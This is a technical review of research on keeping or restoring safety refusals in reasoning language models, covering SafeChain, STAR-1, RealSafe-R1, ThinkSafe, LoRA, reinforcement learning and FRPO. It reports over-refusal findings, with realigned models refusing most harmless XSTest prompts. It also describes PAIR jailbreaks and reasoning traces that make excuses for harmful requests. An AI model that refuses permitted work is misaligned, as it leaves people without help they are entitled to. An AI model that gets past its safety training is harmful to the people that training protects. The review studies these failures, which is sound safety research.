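In Jia and colleagues' tests, SafeChain left the safety of the distilled 7-billion-parameter model unchanged but lowered Qwen3-8B's safety score from 0.73 to 0.49, where 1 is safest. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in Qwen3-8B, whose harmful-answer rate on StrongReject rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. Safety data can therefore weaken a model's refusals when the examples are less cautious than the model.

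How Jiang and colleagues selected the examples may have contributed. According to Lee and colleagues, the SafeChain procedure takes five responses to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if all five are safe. A prompt that gets a safe response half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of being kept, so the dataset contains few of the difficult cases a model most needs to learn from.

STAR-1 is much smaller and more selective. A larger model wrote reasoning guided by safety policies, and another model graded the results and picked the best 1,000. In Lee and colleagues' tests, training on it cut the StrongReject rate of the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 54.0% to 3.5% and lowered reasoning accuracy by about three points. With the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate fell only from 63.6% to 47.9%.

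STAR-1 also transferred poorly to a model from another family. Jia and colleagues found that it raised the safety score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the distilled Qwen model. They suggest that the STAR-1 examples, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote, suited models derived from R1. Granite started out safer and had less room to improve, but the distilled model still ended up safer.

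Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, used more data and a stricter rule. They gave R1 plainly harmful requests and jailbreaks, told it to refuse once it noticed a clear risk, and discarded any response without an explicit refusal. This left 10,000 examples with plainly harmful requests and 5,000 with jailbreaks. They then trained five distilled R1 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, for one pass through the data at the same low learning rate that Jia and colleagues used.

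On StrongReject's 0-to-1 severity scale, the models' scores on plain requests, which had ranged from 0.25 to 0.62, fell to zero. Jailbreaks still worked sometimes. The largest model's score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 against PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request until the attack succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models kept their general ability, because the average score over five tests fell by only 0.1 points in the smallest model and rose in the others. But every model improved on one of those tests, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On the other four, which cover mathematics, science and programming, four of the five models lost roughly one to two points on average, still far less than the loss Huang and colleagues found.

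### Faults in distilled safety reasoning

Training on R1's responses can leave models vulnerable to jailbreaks even when a safety classifier has approved those responses. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026) had R1 respond to harmful questions combined with jailbreak templates. They kept 1,000 responses that a safety classifier had passed, added 100 harmless prompts, and trained four reasoning models on the combined set. The PAIR jailbreak attack still succeeded 63% of the time on average, down from 76% before the training.

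The team then used OpenAI's o3 to search the traces for five faults. In some traces, R1 failed to recognize the danger or wavered over whether to fulfil the harmful request. Others included details useful to the requester, or reached a conclusion that the final answer contradicted. In the fifth fault, "weak vacillation", which was harder to catch, R1 rejected the dangerous request but hesitated over the harmless-looking material around it, such as an instruction to play a character.

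The safety classifier removed most traces with the other faults, so the share of remaining traces with weak vacillation doubled, from 33% to 66%. The researchers tested whether this mattered by comparing training sets of 250 examples. Filtering out the other four faults did no better than the classifier's selection, but filtering out weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. However, only 6.6% of R1's original responses had none of the five faults, so filtering this strictly discards most of them.

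Asking R1 for better responses took less effort. The team wrote a new prompt telling it to assess the risks first, refuse immediately if the request broke the rules, and not look for other ways to help, even in fiction. PAIR's average success rate fell to 13%. Mean reasoning accuracy barely changed in the two distilled Qwen models, but it fell by 3.4 points in Qwen3-14B and by 5.3 in the distilled Llama model, so "largely unaffected" is accurate for only two of the four models.

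Short reasoning traces written by GPT-4o, or traces that checked a request against eight categories of harm, worked about as well as R1's improved responses. Empty traces had erratic effects. The smallest model became no safer, while the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's MATH-500 score fell from 92.2% to 52.2%. The safety figures are imprecise because the team used only 50 harmful questions for each attack. However, Lee and colleagues also found that removing the reasoning from refusals usually made realignment less effective.

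### Examples in the model's own words

If unfamiliar text causes the loss of accuracy, a model should lose less when trained on safety examples it wrote itself. But an unsafe model produces few refusals to learn from. In ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues solve this by telling the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse. They record its response, remove the instruction, and train the model to respond the same way to the request alone. They also collect its ordinary responses to harmless prompts. A safety classifier filters both sets of responses. The prompts are the same as SafeChain's.

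Lee and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer such examples. Let p be the model's original distribution over responses to a prompt, and α the probability that a response passes the safety filter. Let p⁺ be the same distribution restricted to responses that pass. For any distribution r made up only of passing responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p^{+}).$$

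The first term is the change required to make the model safe. The second is the extra change from altering the mix of safe responses it already gave. Suppose a model refuses a request with an explanation 16% of the time and curtly 4% of the time, and otherwise complies. If it learns to always refuse, in the same 4-to-1 proportion, the divergence is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If it learns to always refuse curtly, the divergence doubles to 3.22. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof about correct answers uses the same idea.

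ThinkSafe does not reach this minimum exactly, because the added instruction changes which refusals the model writes. Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which ThinkSafe still stays closer to the original model than a teacher's examples would. Their evidence that it stays closer in practice is indirect. On Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's data had a perplexity of 1.55 under the original model, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1.

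The table compares several methods tested on the same models. Each cell gives the percentage for the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then for Qwen3-4B. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest's harmless prompts. SafePath trains a model only to begin its thinking with a sentence about considering safety first.

| Method | Harmful answers (StrongReject) | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
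|---|---|---|---|
| No realignment | 54.0 / 8.3 | 0.4 / 0.8 | 67.7 / 74.5 |
| DirectRefusal | 0.6 / 3.2 | 50.0 / 32.0 | 62.9 / 74.3 |
| SafeChain | 46.3 / 41.2 | 1.6 / 2.0 | 64.1 / 73.9 |
| STAR-1 | 3.5 / 5.8 | 12.0 / 6.8 | 64.5 / 74.6 |
| SafePath | 51.4 / 7.3 | 0.4 / 1.6 | 66.4 / 75.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 26.5 / 0.3 | 1.6 / 2.8 | 67.6 / 77.2 |

ThinkSafe gave the best balance for Qwen3-4B, but the distilled Llama model still answered a quarter of the harmful requests. In the smallest distilled R1 model, the harmful-answer rate fell only from 82.1% to 74.1%. Lee and colleagues warn that their method assumes a model has some safety knowledge from earlier training. DeepSeek built these distilled models from base models, so they may have had less of that knowledge than Qwen3. Training on a model's own examples may therefore work for restoring safety behavior that has eroded, but a model that never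 learned the behavior may need outside examples, such as STAR-1.

To test whether a teacher's size mattered, Lee and colleagues trained two small models of similar size, from different families, on each other's examples. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on examples from the smallest distilled R1 model. The distilled model was the weaker reasoner, but it also lost accuracy when trained on Qwen3's examples.

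Xie and colleagues instead had the model rephrase the traces and answers in existing safety datasets in its own words, a method they call distribution-grounded refinement. If a rewritten text runs too long or comments on the rewriting task, the original stays in the dataset. The table gives percentages for s1.1-7B. Before realignment, this model had a mean reasoning accuracy of 57.8% and gave safe responses to 38.3% of requests. Every trace in the R1-ACT dataset follows the same three steps.

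| Dataset | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 99.5 | 96.3 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| STAR-1 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT | 98.4 | 98.4 | 21.1 | 42.3 |

Rewriting recovered a lot of accuracy, but the model still ended 9 to 16 points below its starting accuracy. On s1.1-32B, the original DirectRefusal reduced accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0%, while the rewritten version reduced it to 60.1%.

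Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to text that better matches the model's own distribution, but variety may matter as much. The two datasets with fixed patterns improved by 30 and 21 points, while STAR-1, whose reasoning already varied, improved by only 3. Rewriting DirectRefusal replaces one repeated sentence with many different ones, so the experiment can't separate the effects of familiar and varied wording. Having another model rewrite the same sentences would help to separate them.

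The absolute scores may also be unreliable. Xie and colleagues scored the Qwen parent at 19.2% on MATH-500, while Huang and colleagues scored the larger Qwen model at 65.2%, so Xie and colleagues' scoring may have missed correct answers. The differences between datasets are more reliable because they come from the same test setup.

### Small updates to the weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept the DirectRefusal examples and changed how much of the network training could alter. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a restricted addition to it:

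$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A.$$

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α is a fixed scaling number here. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can adjust nearly 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 4 trains 32,768.

Earlier research had suggested that a few directions in a network control refusals, so a small change might be enough to restore safety. Full fine-tuning made much more complicated changes, with an effective rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that many of these changes were unnecessary for safety and interfered with reasoning.

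The experiments tested distilled R1 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. The best LoRA versions of the smaller model matched or slightly exceeded its original accuracy on three of four tests, but scored about three points lower on safety than the fully fine-tuned version. With LoRA, the larger model became about as safe as with full fine-tuning but lost a little accuracy on every test. LoRA ranks of 1 to 8 gave similar accuracy, and a rank of 64 was worse for both accuracy and safety. The smaller model's results are somewhat overstated, because the best of several saved versions were chosen using the same tests on which the results are reported.

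It is still uncertain why LoRA works. Its changes overlapped slightly less with the original weights than those from full fine-tuning, but reducing the overlap further did not consistently improve results. LoRA may work because it changes the model less.

LoRA does not guarantee safety either. Xie and colleagues used a compressed form of it, with a lower learning rate, to train s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal. The model's scores on three safety tests stayed the same, which suggests that the training had hardly affected it. When they instead trained the model this way on the rewritten examples, 98.7% of its responses were safe, and its mean reasoning accuracy was slightly higher than the original model's. This combination of both remedies gave the best result in their study.

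Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure refusals of harmless requests, so their title's claim that LoRA is "all you need" is premature. Lee and colleagues also used LoRA for DirectRefusal, though with a higher rank and in different parts of the network. In their experiment, Qwen3-4B kept its reasoning accuracy but refused 32% of harmless XSTest prompts. Limiting the update with LoRA can preserve a model's mathematical ability without teaching it which requests to refuse.

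### Reinforcement learning with a safety reward

Jia and colleagues had the model write its own responses to STAR-1's prompts during training, and a separate reward model scored each response together with its thinking trace. They trained with REINFORCE++, which Cho and colleagues had also used in one of their reasoning runs, but rewarded safe behaviour instead of correct maths answers.

The table compares this with imitating STAR-1's responses. AttaQ rates the harmlessness of answers to adversarial questions on a scale from 0 to 1, and Air-Bench measures the share of risky requests the model refuses. The last two columns are percentages.

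| Model and training | AttaQ | Air-Bench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B, no realignment | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, imitation | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, no realignment | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

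Reinforcement learning made both models safer with almost no loss of accuracy. Its advantage over imitation is smaller than Jia and colleagues suggest, because imitation training on the STAR-1 dataset also preserved most of the models' reasoning. The large losses they attribute to imitation came mainly from two other datasets, SafeChain and R2D-R1. Since imitation worked well with good data, the choice of examples seems to matter at least as much as the method.

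They also measured how uncertain the distilled model was about its next word after words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where it often reconsiders. On mathematics problems, average uncertainty was 3.12 bits before realignment, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after imitation (3 bits corresponds to eight equally likely choices). On harmful prompts, both methods reduced it from 0.24 bits to about 0.1. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model more decisive about harmful requests while leaving it freer to explore solutions in mathematics than imitation did. However, these averages do not show that exploration caused the higher scores.

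On the smallest Qwen3 model, Lee and colleagues found that GRPO gave better reasoning than ThinkSafe (45.7% against 44.0%) but worse safety. The combined failure rate, which averages three harmful-answer rates with over-refusal, fell from 48.2% to 37.0% with GRPO and to 29.7% with ThinkSafe. GRPO took 21.3 hours, and ThinkSafe took about three, including the time to generate its data.

Jia and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it is unclear how much of the extra safety came from the model becoming more cautious in general. Their mathematics scores show only that the model does not refuse ordinary problems.

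### Refusals of harmless requests

The RealSafe models show how much a reasoning benchmark can miss. The table gives the percentage of XSTest prompts that the distilled R1 models fully refused before and after realignment.

| Parameters (billions) | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18.0 → 72.0 | 35.5 → 85.5 |
| 7 | 8.4 → 88.8 | 35.5 → 98.0 |
| 8 | 6.8 → 35.6 | 24.5 → 87.0 |
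| 14 | 4.8 → 23.6 | 24.5 → 87.0 |
| 32 | 4.8 → 18.8 | 26.5 → 81.0 |

One model refused 222 of 250 harmless prompts, so it is hard to defend Zhang, Zeng and colleagues' description of the increase in refusals as slight. Even the largest model declined to explain how best to "execute a risky plan". The team suspected that the models refused because the training data lacked harmless examples.

Later results support that explanation. Zhang, Loye and colleagues generated safety data with the same RealSafe prompt, but they included 100 harmless examples and used far fewer harmful ones than the RealSafe team. Their distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters each refused 5.3% of harmless test prompts. That rate probably understates over-refusal in ordinary use, because the harmless training examples came from XSTest, as did the test prompts. ThinkSafe's data also includes harmless prompts,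 and its over-refusal rates ranged from 0.4% to 6.4% across seven models.

SafePath also kept over-refusal below 5% in Lee and colleagues' tests, but it barely reduced harmful answers, so the low over-refusal rate is of little use.

### Whether ten examples are enough

Xie and colleagues repeated their realignment of s1.1-7B with only ten examples from each dataset. The share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%. They concluded that the model already had the necessary safety knowledge and that realignment mainly activated it.

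Their own test on harmless prompts suggests that the model had learned something simpler. The table gives the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model did not refuse, which was 100% before realignment.

| Dataset | About 1,000 examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 49.8 | 51.8 |
| STAR-1 | 49.2 | 30.2 |
| R1-ACT | 81.2 | 43.8 |

After training on ten STAR-1 examples, the model responded safely to 98.2% of the harmful prompts but refused about 70% of the harmless ones. It seems to have learned a refusal template and applied it widely. If training had instead activated its existing knowledge of harm, the model should have kept answering most harmless prompts. Xie and colleagues also read responses from models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 and found many stock phrases from the safety data.

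The model may well have already known which requests were harmful, too. Yong and Bach had found that reasoning models usually recognize harmful requests, and ten examples cannot teach a model much about the full range of dangerous subjects. But learning to refuse more often is different from learning to use that knowledge to decide when to refuse.

The full R1-ACT dataset gives the best clue to what was missing. It includes both harmful and harmless requests, and each trace contains an assessment of whether the request is harmful before the answer begins. Xie and colleagues drew ten examples from it, all of them harmful, so their training set had no case where that assessment led to a helpful answer. A fairer test of the activation claim would train on five harmful requests and five harmless ones that sound alarming, then measure how often the model answers harmful requests and how often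 it refuses harmless ones.

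## Putting safety data into the capability stages

In mixed training, developers put safety examples or safety rewards into the stage that teaches the capability, so the model keeps practising safe behaviour while it learns to reason. Realignment instead repairs refusals after reasoning training has damaged them. Small tests suggest that mixed training reduces accuracy only slightly. But whoever trains the model next may leave the safety data out, and refusals can then weaken as before. Researchers have therefore also tried teaching safety before post-training begins, and training models so that their refusals withstand later changes to the weights.

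### How safety and capability share a stage

Developers start with harmful requests, often from public datasets, and usually add harmless ones. In imitation training, each harmful request needs a safe response in the same format as the capability examples. For a reasoning model, that means a thinking trace as well as a refusal. The developers then shuffle the safety examples among the mathematics and code examples, so one update to the weights may draw on both. Because the training data now includes refusals, weight changes that would stop the model from refusing fit the data less well.

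Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each kind of prompt instead of a target response. Leaving out the KL penalty, the quantity to maximize is roughly

$$J(\pi) = a\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{task}}}[f(x,Y)] + b\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{harm}}}[s(x,Y)] + c\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{benign}}}[u(x,Y)].$$

Here a, b and c are the shares of capability tasks, harmful requests and harmless requests among the prompts. The function f checks correctness, s scores safety, and u scores helpfulness. DeepSeek combined all three kinds of reward in R1's last stage. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used the safety and helpfulness rewards in a separate safety stage, scoring responses to 1,000 harmful prompts for safety and responses to 1,000 harmless prompts for helpfulness.

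GRPO never compares safety scores directly with mathematics scores, because it compares only attempts at the same prompt. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 15 of 16 attempts, and each refusal earns 1 while the harmful answer earns 0. The formula DeepSeek used gives the harmful answer an advantage of −3.87 and each refusal +0.26, so training strongly discourages the rare failure. If the model refuses all 16 times, every advantage is zero and the reward from that prompt has no effect on training. The safety reward therefore mainly affects training when refusals start to fail. Adding harmful requests to the training prompts also extends the KL penalty to them, which directly limits changes in refusals.

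The harmless requests stop the model from refusing everything. If all the prompts were harmful, a model that always refused would get a perfect score. Some of the harmless requests need to sound dangerous. Mathematics problems alone are weak protection, because a model can solve them and still refuse every question that mentions a weapon or a password.

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of harmful prompts in the training data for Qwen3-4B while keeping the total amount fixed. With no harmful prompts, the harmful-answer rate stayed high. With only harmful prompts, it fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and general ability dropped. A share of 25% gave the best balance. That figure is specific to their data and model, so other developers would have to find their own.

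### Fifty safety examples beside a thousand

Yong and Bach ran the clearest small test of mixed training. They retrained s1.1-7B from the same instruction-tuned Qwen model, with the original settings and 1,000 reasoning examples, but added safety examples drawn at random from STAR-1. They also changed the markers around STAR-1's thinking traces to match those in s1.1's data.

With 50 safety examples, less than 5% of the total, the new model refused over 95% of harmful requests. Its accuracy on GPQA and MATH-500 did not fall. The original reasoning models in the same study gave harmful answers to at least 60% of StrongReject requests.

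Both safety benchmarks in the test, StrongReject and SORRY-Bench, contain only harmful requests, so the refusal rate cannot show whether the model also began to refuse harmless ones. Xie and colleagues had found that problem when they realigned the ordinary s1.1-7B with ten STAR-1 examples. Yong and Bach also gave the model 500 tokens of thinking in the safety tests but up to 8,000 in the reasoning tests, so the safety and reasoning results come from different conditions.

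Mixed training did not remove self-jailbreaking either, since about 37% of the new model's safe responses still had excuses in the trace. A developer who shows traces to users would need to check the traces separately from the responses.

Yong and Bach conclude that mixing safety data into reasoning training requires much less of it than adding a separate safety stage afterwards. Xie and colleagues' experiment weakens this claim, since their ten safety examples also restored refusals when added after reasoning training. Accuracy is a stronger argument for mixing. Adding the full STAR-1 set afterwards lowered s1.1-7B's mean reasoning accuracy by about 17 points, while the mixed version kept its reasoning ability. But Xie and colleagues used a high learning rate and different reasoning tests, so mixing may not explain the whole difference.

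### Deliberative alignment

The STAR-1 examples follow an approach that OpenAI developed for its o-series reasoning models. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described it in *Deliberative Alignment* in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. The method teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about that policy before answering.

OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without safety data. It gave the model prompts and the relevant policy, and the model wrote a reasoning trace that applied the policy to each request, followed by an answer. A judge model with access to the policy selected the best responses. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model to produce the selected traces and answers, so the model had to recall the rules itself. In a later round of reinforcement learning, the judge scored the model's answers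 to safety-related prompts. OpenAI hid the traces from the judge to avoid teaching the model to write reasoning that merely looked good to it.

Safety examples that contain the same kind of reasoning the model uses for other tasks directly address the missing coverage in the thinking trace. Ordinary refusal training shows the model which answer to give but not how to reach it after a long trace. ThinkSafe takes a similar approach, adding an instruction to refuse and removing it before training, but that instruction contains no policy for the model to learn.

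Yong and Bach note that other researchers have overcome the refusals of models trained to reason about safety, using jailbreaks that target the reasoning itself.

### Safety rewards in reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO twice on the base version of Qwen3-4B, with 5,000 prompts each time. In one run, half the prompts concerned safety and had a safety reward. In the other, all the prompts were general. The general-only run ended 13.2 percentage points less safe, with little change in general ability. So mixing in safety prompts made a large difference to safety, at least in a model with no earlier safety training.

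The base model started with few refusals to lose, which limits what the result shows about erosion. The safety prompts mainly taught it new behaviour. The general tests covered mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction-following, so they would not reveal whether the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous.

In *JT-Safe-V2*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) at China Mobile's Jiutian research group used GRPO to train a model meant for practical use on four rewards at once: factual accuracy, safety, format and helpfulness. A stronger model judged safety against written categories of risk, and violations reduced the reward. The test for helpfulness depended on the task. Software compared mathematical answers with the correct ones, and programs had to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing code. To check facts, the system retrieved evidence from the training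 data and trusted websites instead of relying on a judge model's memory.

The group also taught safety in the preceding imitation stage by adding a short system-prompt instruction to put safety first. The group supplies a default version of this instruction when the model is in use. People who download the weights and leave the instruction out may get less safe behaviour, because the model learned to associate safe behaviour with the instruction.

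The finished 35-billion-parameter model scored between 99% and 100% on three Chinese tests of values and 100% on SimpleSafetyTests. Feng and colleagues ran these tests themselves, and none of the 20 benchmarks mainly tests over-refusal. The scores show that a model can go through mixed training and still do well on standard safety tests. However, Feng and colleagues compared the model with other companies' models rather than with a version trained without the safety reward, so the results don't show how much the mixing contributed.

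### Safety data in the pipelines of later open models

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models received safety data during imitation training, followed by reinforcement learning on one capability after another. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and trained them by imitation in two stages. Both stages used mathematics, science and code data, along with a general collection of 2.8 million examples that included safety. The second stage added tool use and software engineering.

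For each prompt in the general examples, Wang and colleagues generated one response with a thinking trace and one without, which should help safety coverage. If they did this for the safety prompts too, the 8-billion-parameter model, which can work in either mode, learned safe behaviour in both. This matters because turning on thinking more than doubled the number of harmful requests that succeeded against one of the first Qwen3 models.

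The quality of the safety responses is less certain. An updated DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses with traces and an updated DeepSeek-V3 wrote the others, though Wang and colleagues kept some of the original responses. In the FlagEval team's tests, both DeepSeek models answered about 30% of plain harmful requests. Wang and colleagues used another model to filter out poor responses, but a general quality check may not catch a helpful answer to a request the model should have refused.

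Tool use may have received less safety coverage than chat. The tool data has 310,000 conversations, including some in which the model must ask a question first, use several tools, or recognize that no suitable tool exists. Wang and colleagues mention no harmful tasks among them. Training on chat safety examples and tool examples in the same stage does not guarantee that the model will refuse to act on a harmful request, although Anthropic's work suggests that safety examples that include tool descriptions help a little.

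Reinforcement learning then covered human preferences, instruction-following, mathematics, code and software engineering, in that order. Wang and colleagues report that later stages rarely lowered scores from earlier ones, and offer several reasons. The model trains on its own responses, so old behaviours keep appearing if they remain useful. Responses are rewarded for good outcomes rather than for matching one fixed text. The rewards for different subjects also mostly agree, because correct, concise answers score well in all of them.

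These reasons apply less well to refusals. A model solving mathematics problems is not asked to refuse harmful requests, so refusals do not keep appearing in its training responses. The rewards may also conflict. Wang and colleagues expect forgetting where a new reward conflicts with an old one on similar prompts, and a request to break into a computer can look much like a legitimate programming task. Their main benchmarks cover knowledge, instruction-following, mathematics, code and tool use, but not safety, so the claim that little is forgotten remains untested for refusals.

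OLMo 3's imitation data included safety examples, but Latif and colleagues found that unsafe answers still became more common during preference training. This gives some reason for caution about relying on safety data in the imitation stage to prevent such increases later.

| Model | Stages after the base model | Where safety data appears | Safety of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade | Two imitation stages, preference training, then reinforcement learning on instructions, mathematics, code and software engineering | Both imitation stages | Not among the main benchmarks |
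| OLMo 3 Think | Imitation, preference training, reinforcement learning | Imitation stage | 7.6% unsafe on SORRY-Bench and 15.3% on AILuminate, according to Latif and colleagues |
| JT-Safe-V2 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning with four rewards | Both stages | Near the maximum on several of 20 benchmarks, according to its developers |

Capability training is also growing. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a larger NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any one token. For this model, NVIDIA substantially increased the variety of its reinforcement learning environments, the amount of agent data, and the amount of post-training on multi-step tasks that use tools. The company released environments and datasets from this work, so other developers can add the same abilities to models with quite different safety training.

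### Teaching safety before post-training

Some researchers want safety in place before a model learns to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues introduce it during midtraining, on the theory that safe behaviour and good reasoning need the same skills. For example, to help someone recover an online account, a model must understand how services check identity. The same knowledge can help it notice when a request would give a stranger access.

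The team began with 185,000 safety and general prompts. The base model received each prompt with a label marking it as safe or unsafe and a reference answer, then wrote a short document in a fixed format. The document set out the task, the relevant knowledge, the constraints, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. The model then used the document to write a reasoning trace and an answer. A larger Qwen3 model checked the results, and the team kept the best response for each prompt, dropping prompts for which none passed after several attempts. Training on the remaining documents and traces used about 200 million tokens, compared with trillions in pretraining.

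The average harmful-answer rate fell from 34.1% to 6.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 25.4% to 4.9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. General scores also rose, from 47.6% to 73.1% for Qwen3-4B. Much of that rise probably came from the models learning to answer questions in the expected form, which base models do badly. After ordinary imitation training, the midtrained models had a much smaller lead in general ability over the best alternatives, and sometimes none.

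The more important test measured how often models gave harmful answers after later training with no safety data. Zhao and colleagues trained each model on about 10,000 examples, which were either half safety and half general or all general. They compared their method with two earlier datasets, Safety Pretraining and Alignment Pretraining, which also supply safety data before imitation training. Each cell gives the harmful-answer rate after the balanced set, then after the general-only set.

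| Safety data before imitation training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 / 26.3 | 10.8 / 13.6 | 12.6 / 11.6 |
| Safety Pretraining | 12.4 / 37.1 | 7.7 / 17.3 | 5.0 / 15.9 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 12.3 / 28.0 | 7.3 / 14.5 | 4.6 / 18.0 |
| Safety midtraining | 8.9 / 11.2 | 5.5 / 7.6 | 3.4 / 5.1 |

Early safety data was evidently not enough by itself. Models trained on the two older datasets did well when the later stage also included safety examples. When it didn't, they gave more harmful answers at all three sizes than models with no early safety data. The older datasets were much larger, at about 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion tokens, so quantity does not explain why the effects of safety midtraining lasted better.

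The comparison favoured the new method in one respect. The midtrained models learned from general examples they had written themselves, in the same reasoning format as their safety data, so even a general-only set may have given them practice at considering consequences. The models trained on the older datasets learned from another model's text, which usually changes a model more. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the self-written examples with ones from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the 4-billion-parameter midtrained model's harmful-answer rate rose from 5.9% to 9.4%, averaged over three mixtures of safety and general data. That was still far below the 26.2% for a model without midtraining, so most of the advantage does not depend on self-written examples.

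None of these later stages resembles the heavy reasoning training used to produce s1.1 or the distilled R1 models. Training on 10,000 examples in a familiar format, or reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts, may be a much weaker test of whether a model's refusals survive than training it to write long reasoning traces like a teacher model's.

### Refusals that withstand further training

Adding safety data to a later training stage works only if the developer of that stage does it. Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that this is too weak a safeguard for models that others will train, since ordinary fine-tuning can still erode refusals if those developers skip the recommended procedure. They propose changing the original safety training so that its effects survive later training.

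Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), looks for a model that stays safe even after the worst change within a certain distance:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{Q:\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \pi) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q}\big[r(x,Y)\big].$$

Here π is the model in safety training, Q is any model that later training might produce from it, r is the reward, and ρ limits how far Q may move on average. Developers can't try every possible Q, but the inner minimum has a known solution. It turns the problem into maximizing

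$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \pi}\big[e^{-r(x,Y)/\lambda}\big],$$

where a smaller λ gives more weight to the worst responses. As λ grows very large, the expression becomes the ordinary average reward and the method becomes GRPO.

Suppose one model's responses to a harmful request always earn a safety reward of 0.8, while 90% of another model's responses earn 1 and 10% earn 0. GRPO favours the second model because its average is higher, at 0.9. With λ set to 0.2, the expression above gives 0.80 for the first model and about 0.45 for the second, so FRPO favours the first. This is because a small change can make an existing bad response much more common, while a model that almost never gives bad responses has to change more before it becomes unsafe.

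Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, then fine-tuned them on everyday instructions from Alpaca or on school mathematics from GSM8K. Both models kept more of their refusals than versions trained with GRPO on the same safety data. Mathematics training still eroded refusals in the FRPO version of Mistral, but more slowly than in the GRPO version. The two versions scored similarly on GSM8K afterwards (56.2% for FRPO and 55.5% for GRPO), so the added durability did not come from learning less.

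The same method also helped preserve mathematical ability. A mathematics model trained with GRPO fell from 73.0% to 42.3% on MATH-500 after further training on code, while the best FRPO version fell from 73.0% to 64.5%. Both became about equally good at programming.

It is uncertain how much FRPO would help a reasoning model. Its guarantee covers only changes within a chosen distance. Sabbaghi and colleagues set that distance by studying short fine-tuning runs, most of which moved the model by a KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token. Kini and colleagues' drift measurements suggest that teaching a chat model to write long traces can change it much more, although long responses inflate those measurements. If reasoning training moves a model beyond the chosen distance, FRPO may still slow the loss of refusals, but the guarantee no longer applies.

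### When later training leaves the safety data out

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues claim that adding safety samples during fine-tuning does not reliably preserve safety once training continues. This seems to count against mixed training, but their experiments support the claim only for mixed training followed by a stage with no safety data.

Base models were trained on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones with safe responses, then on 10,000 harmless instructions alone. The natural safe responses explained the danger of each request instead of repeating a fixed refusal. The table gives harmful-answer rates on AdvBench.

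| Model and safe responses | After mixed training (%) | After harmless data alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, natural responses | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B, fixed refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 |
| Mistral-7B, natural responses | 10.5 | 70.1 |

Better responses helped, but no version stayed safe. In a separate experiment, an instruction-tuned Mistral model gave harmful answers to about 0.1% of requests after preference training for safety, and to 75.4% after it was then trained on the harmless data. Its nearly perfect safety score therefore gave almost no indication of how long the safety would last.

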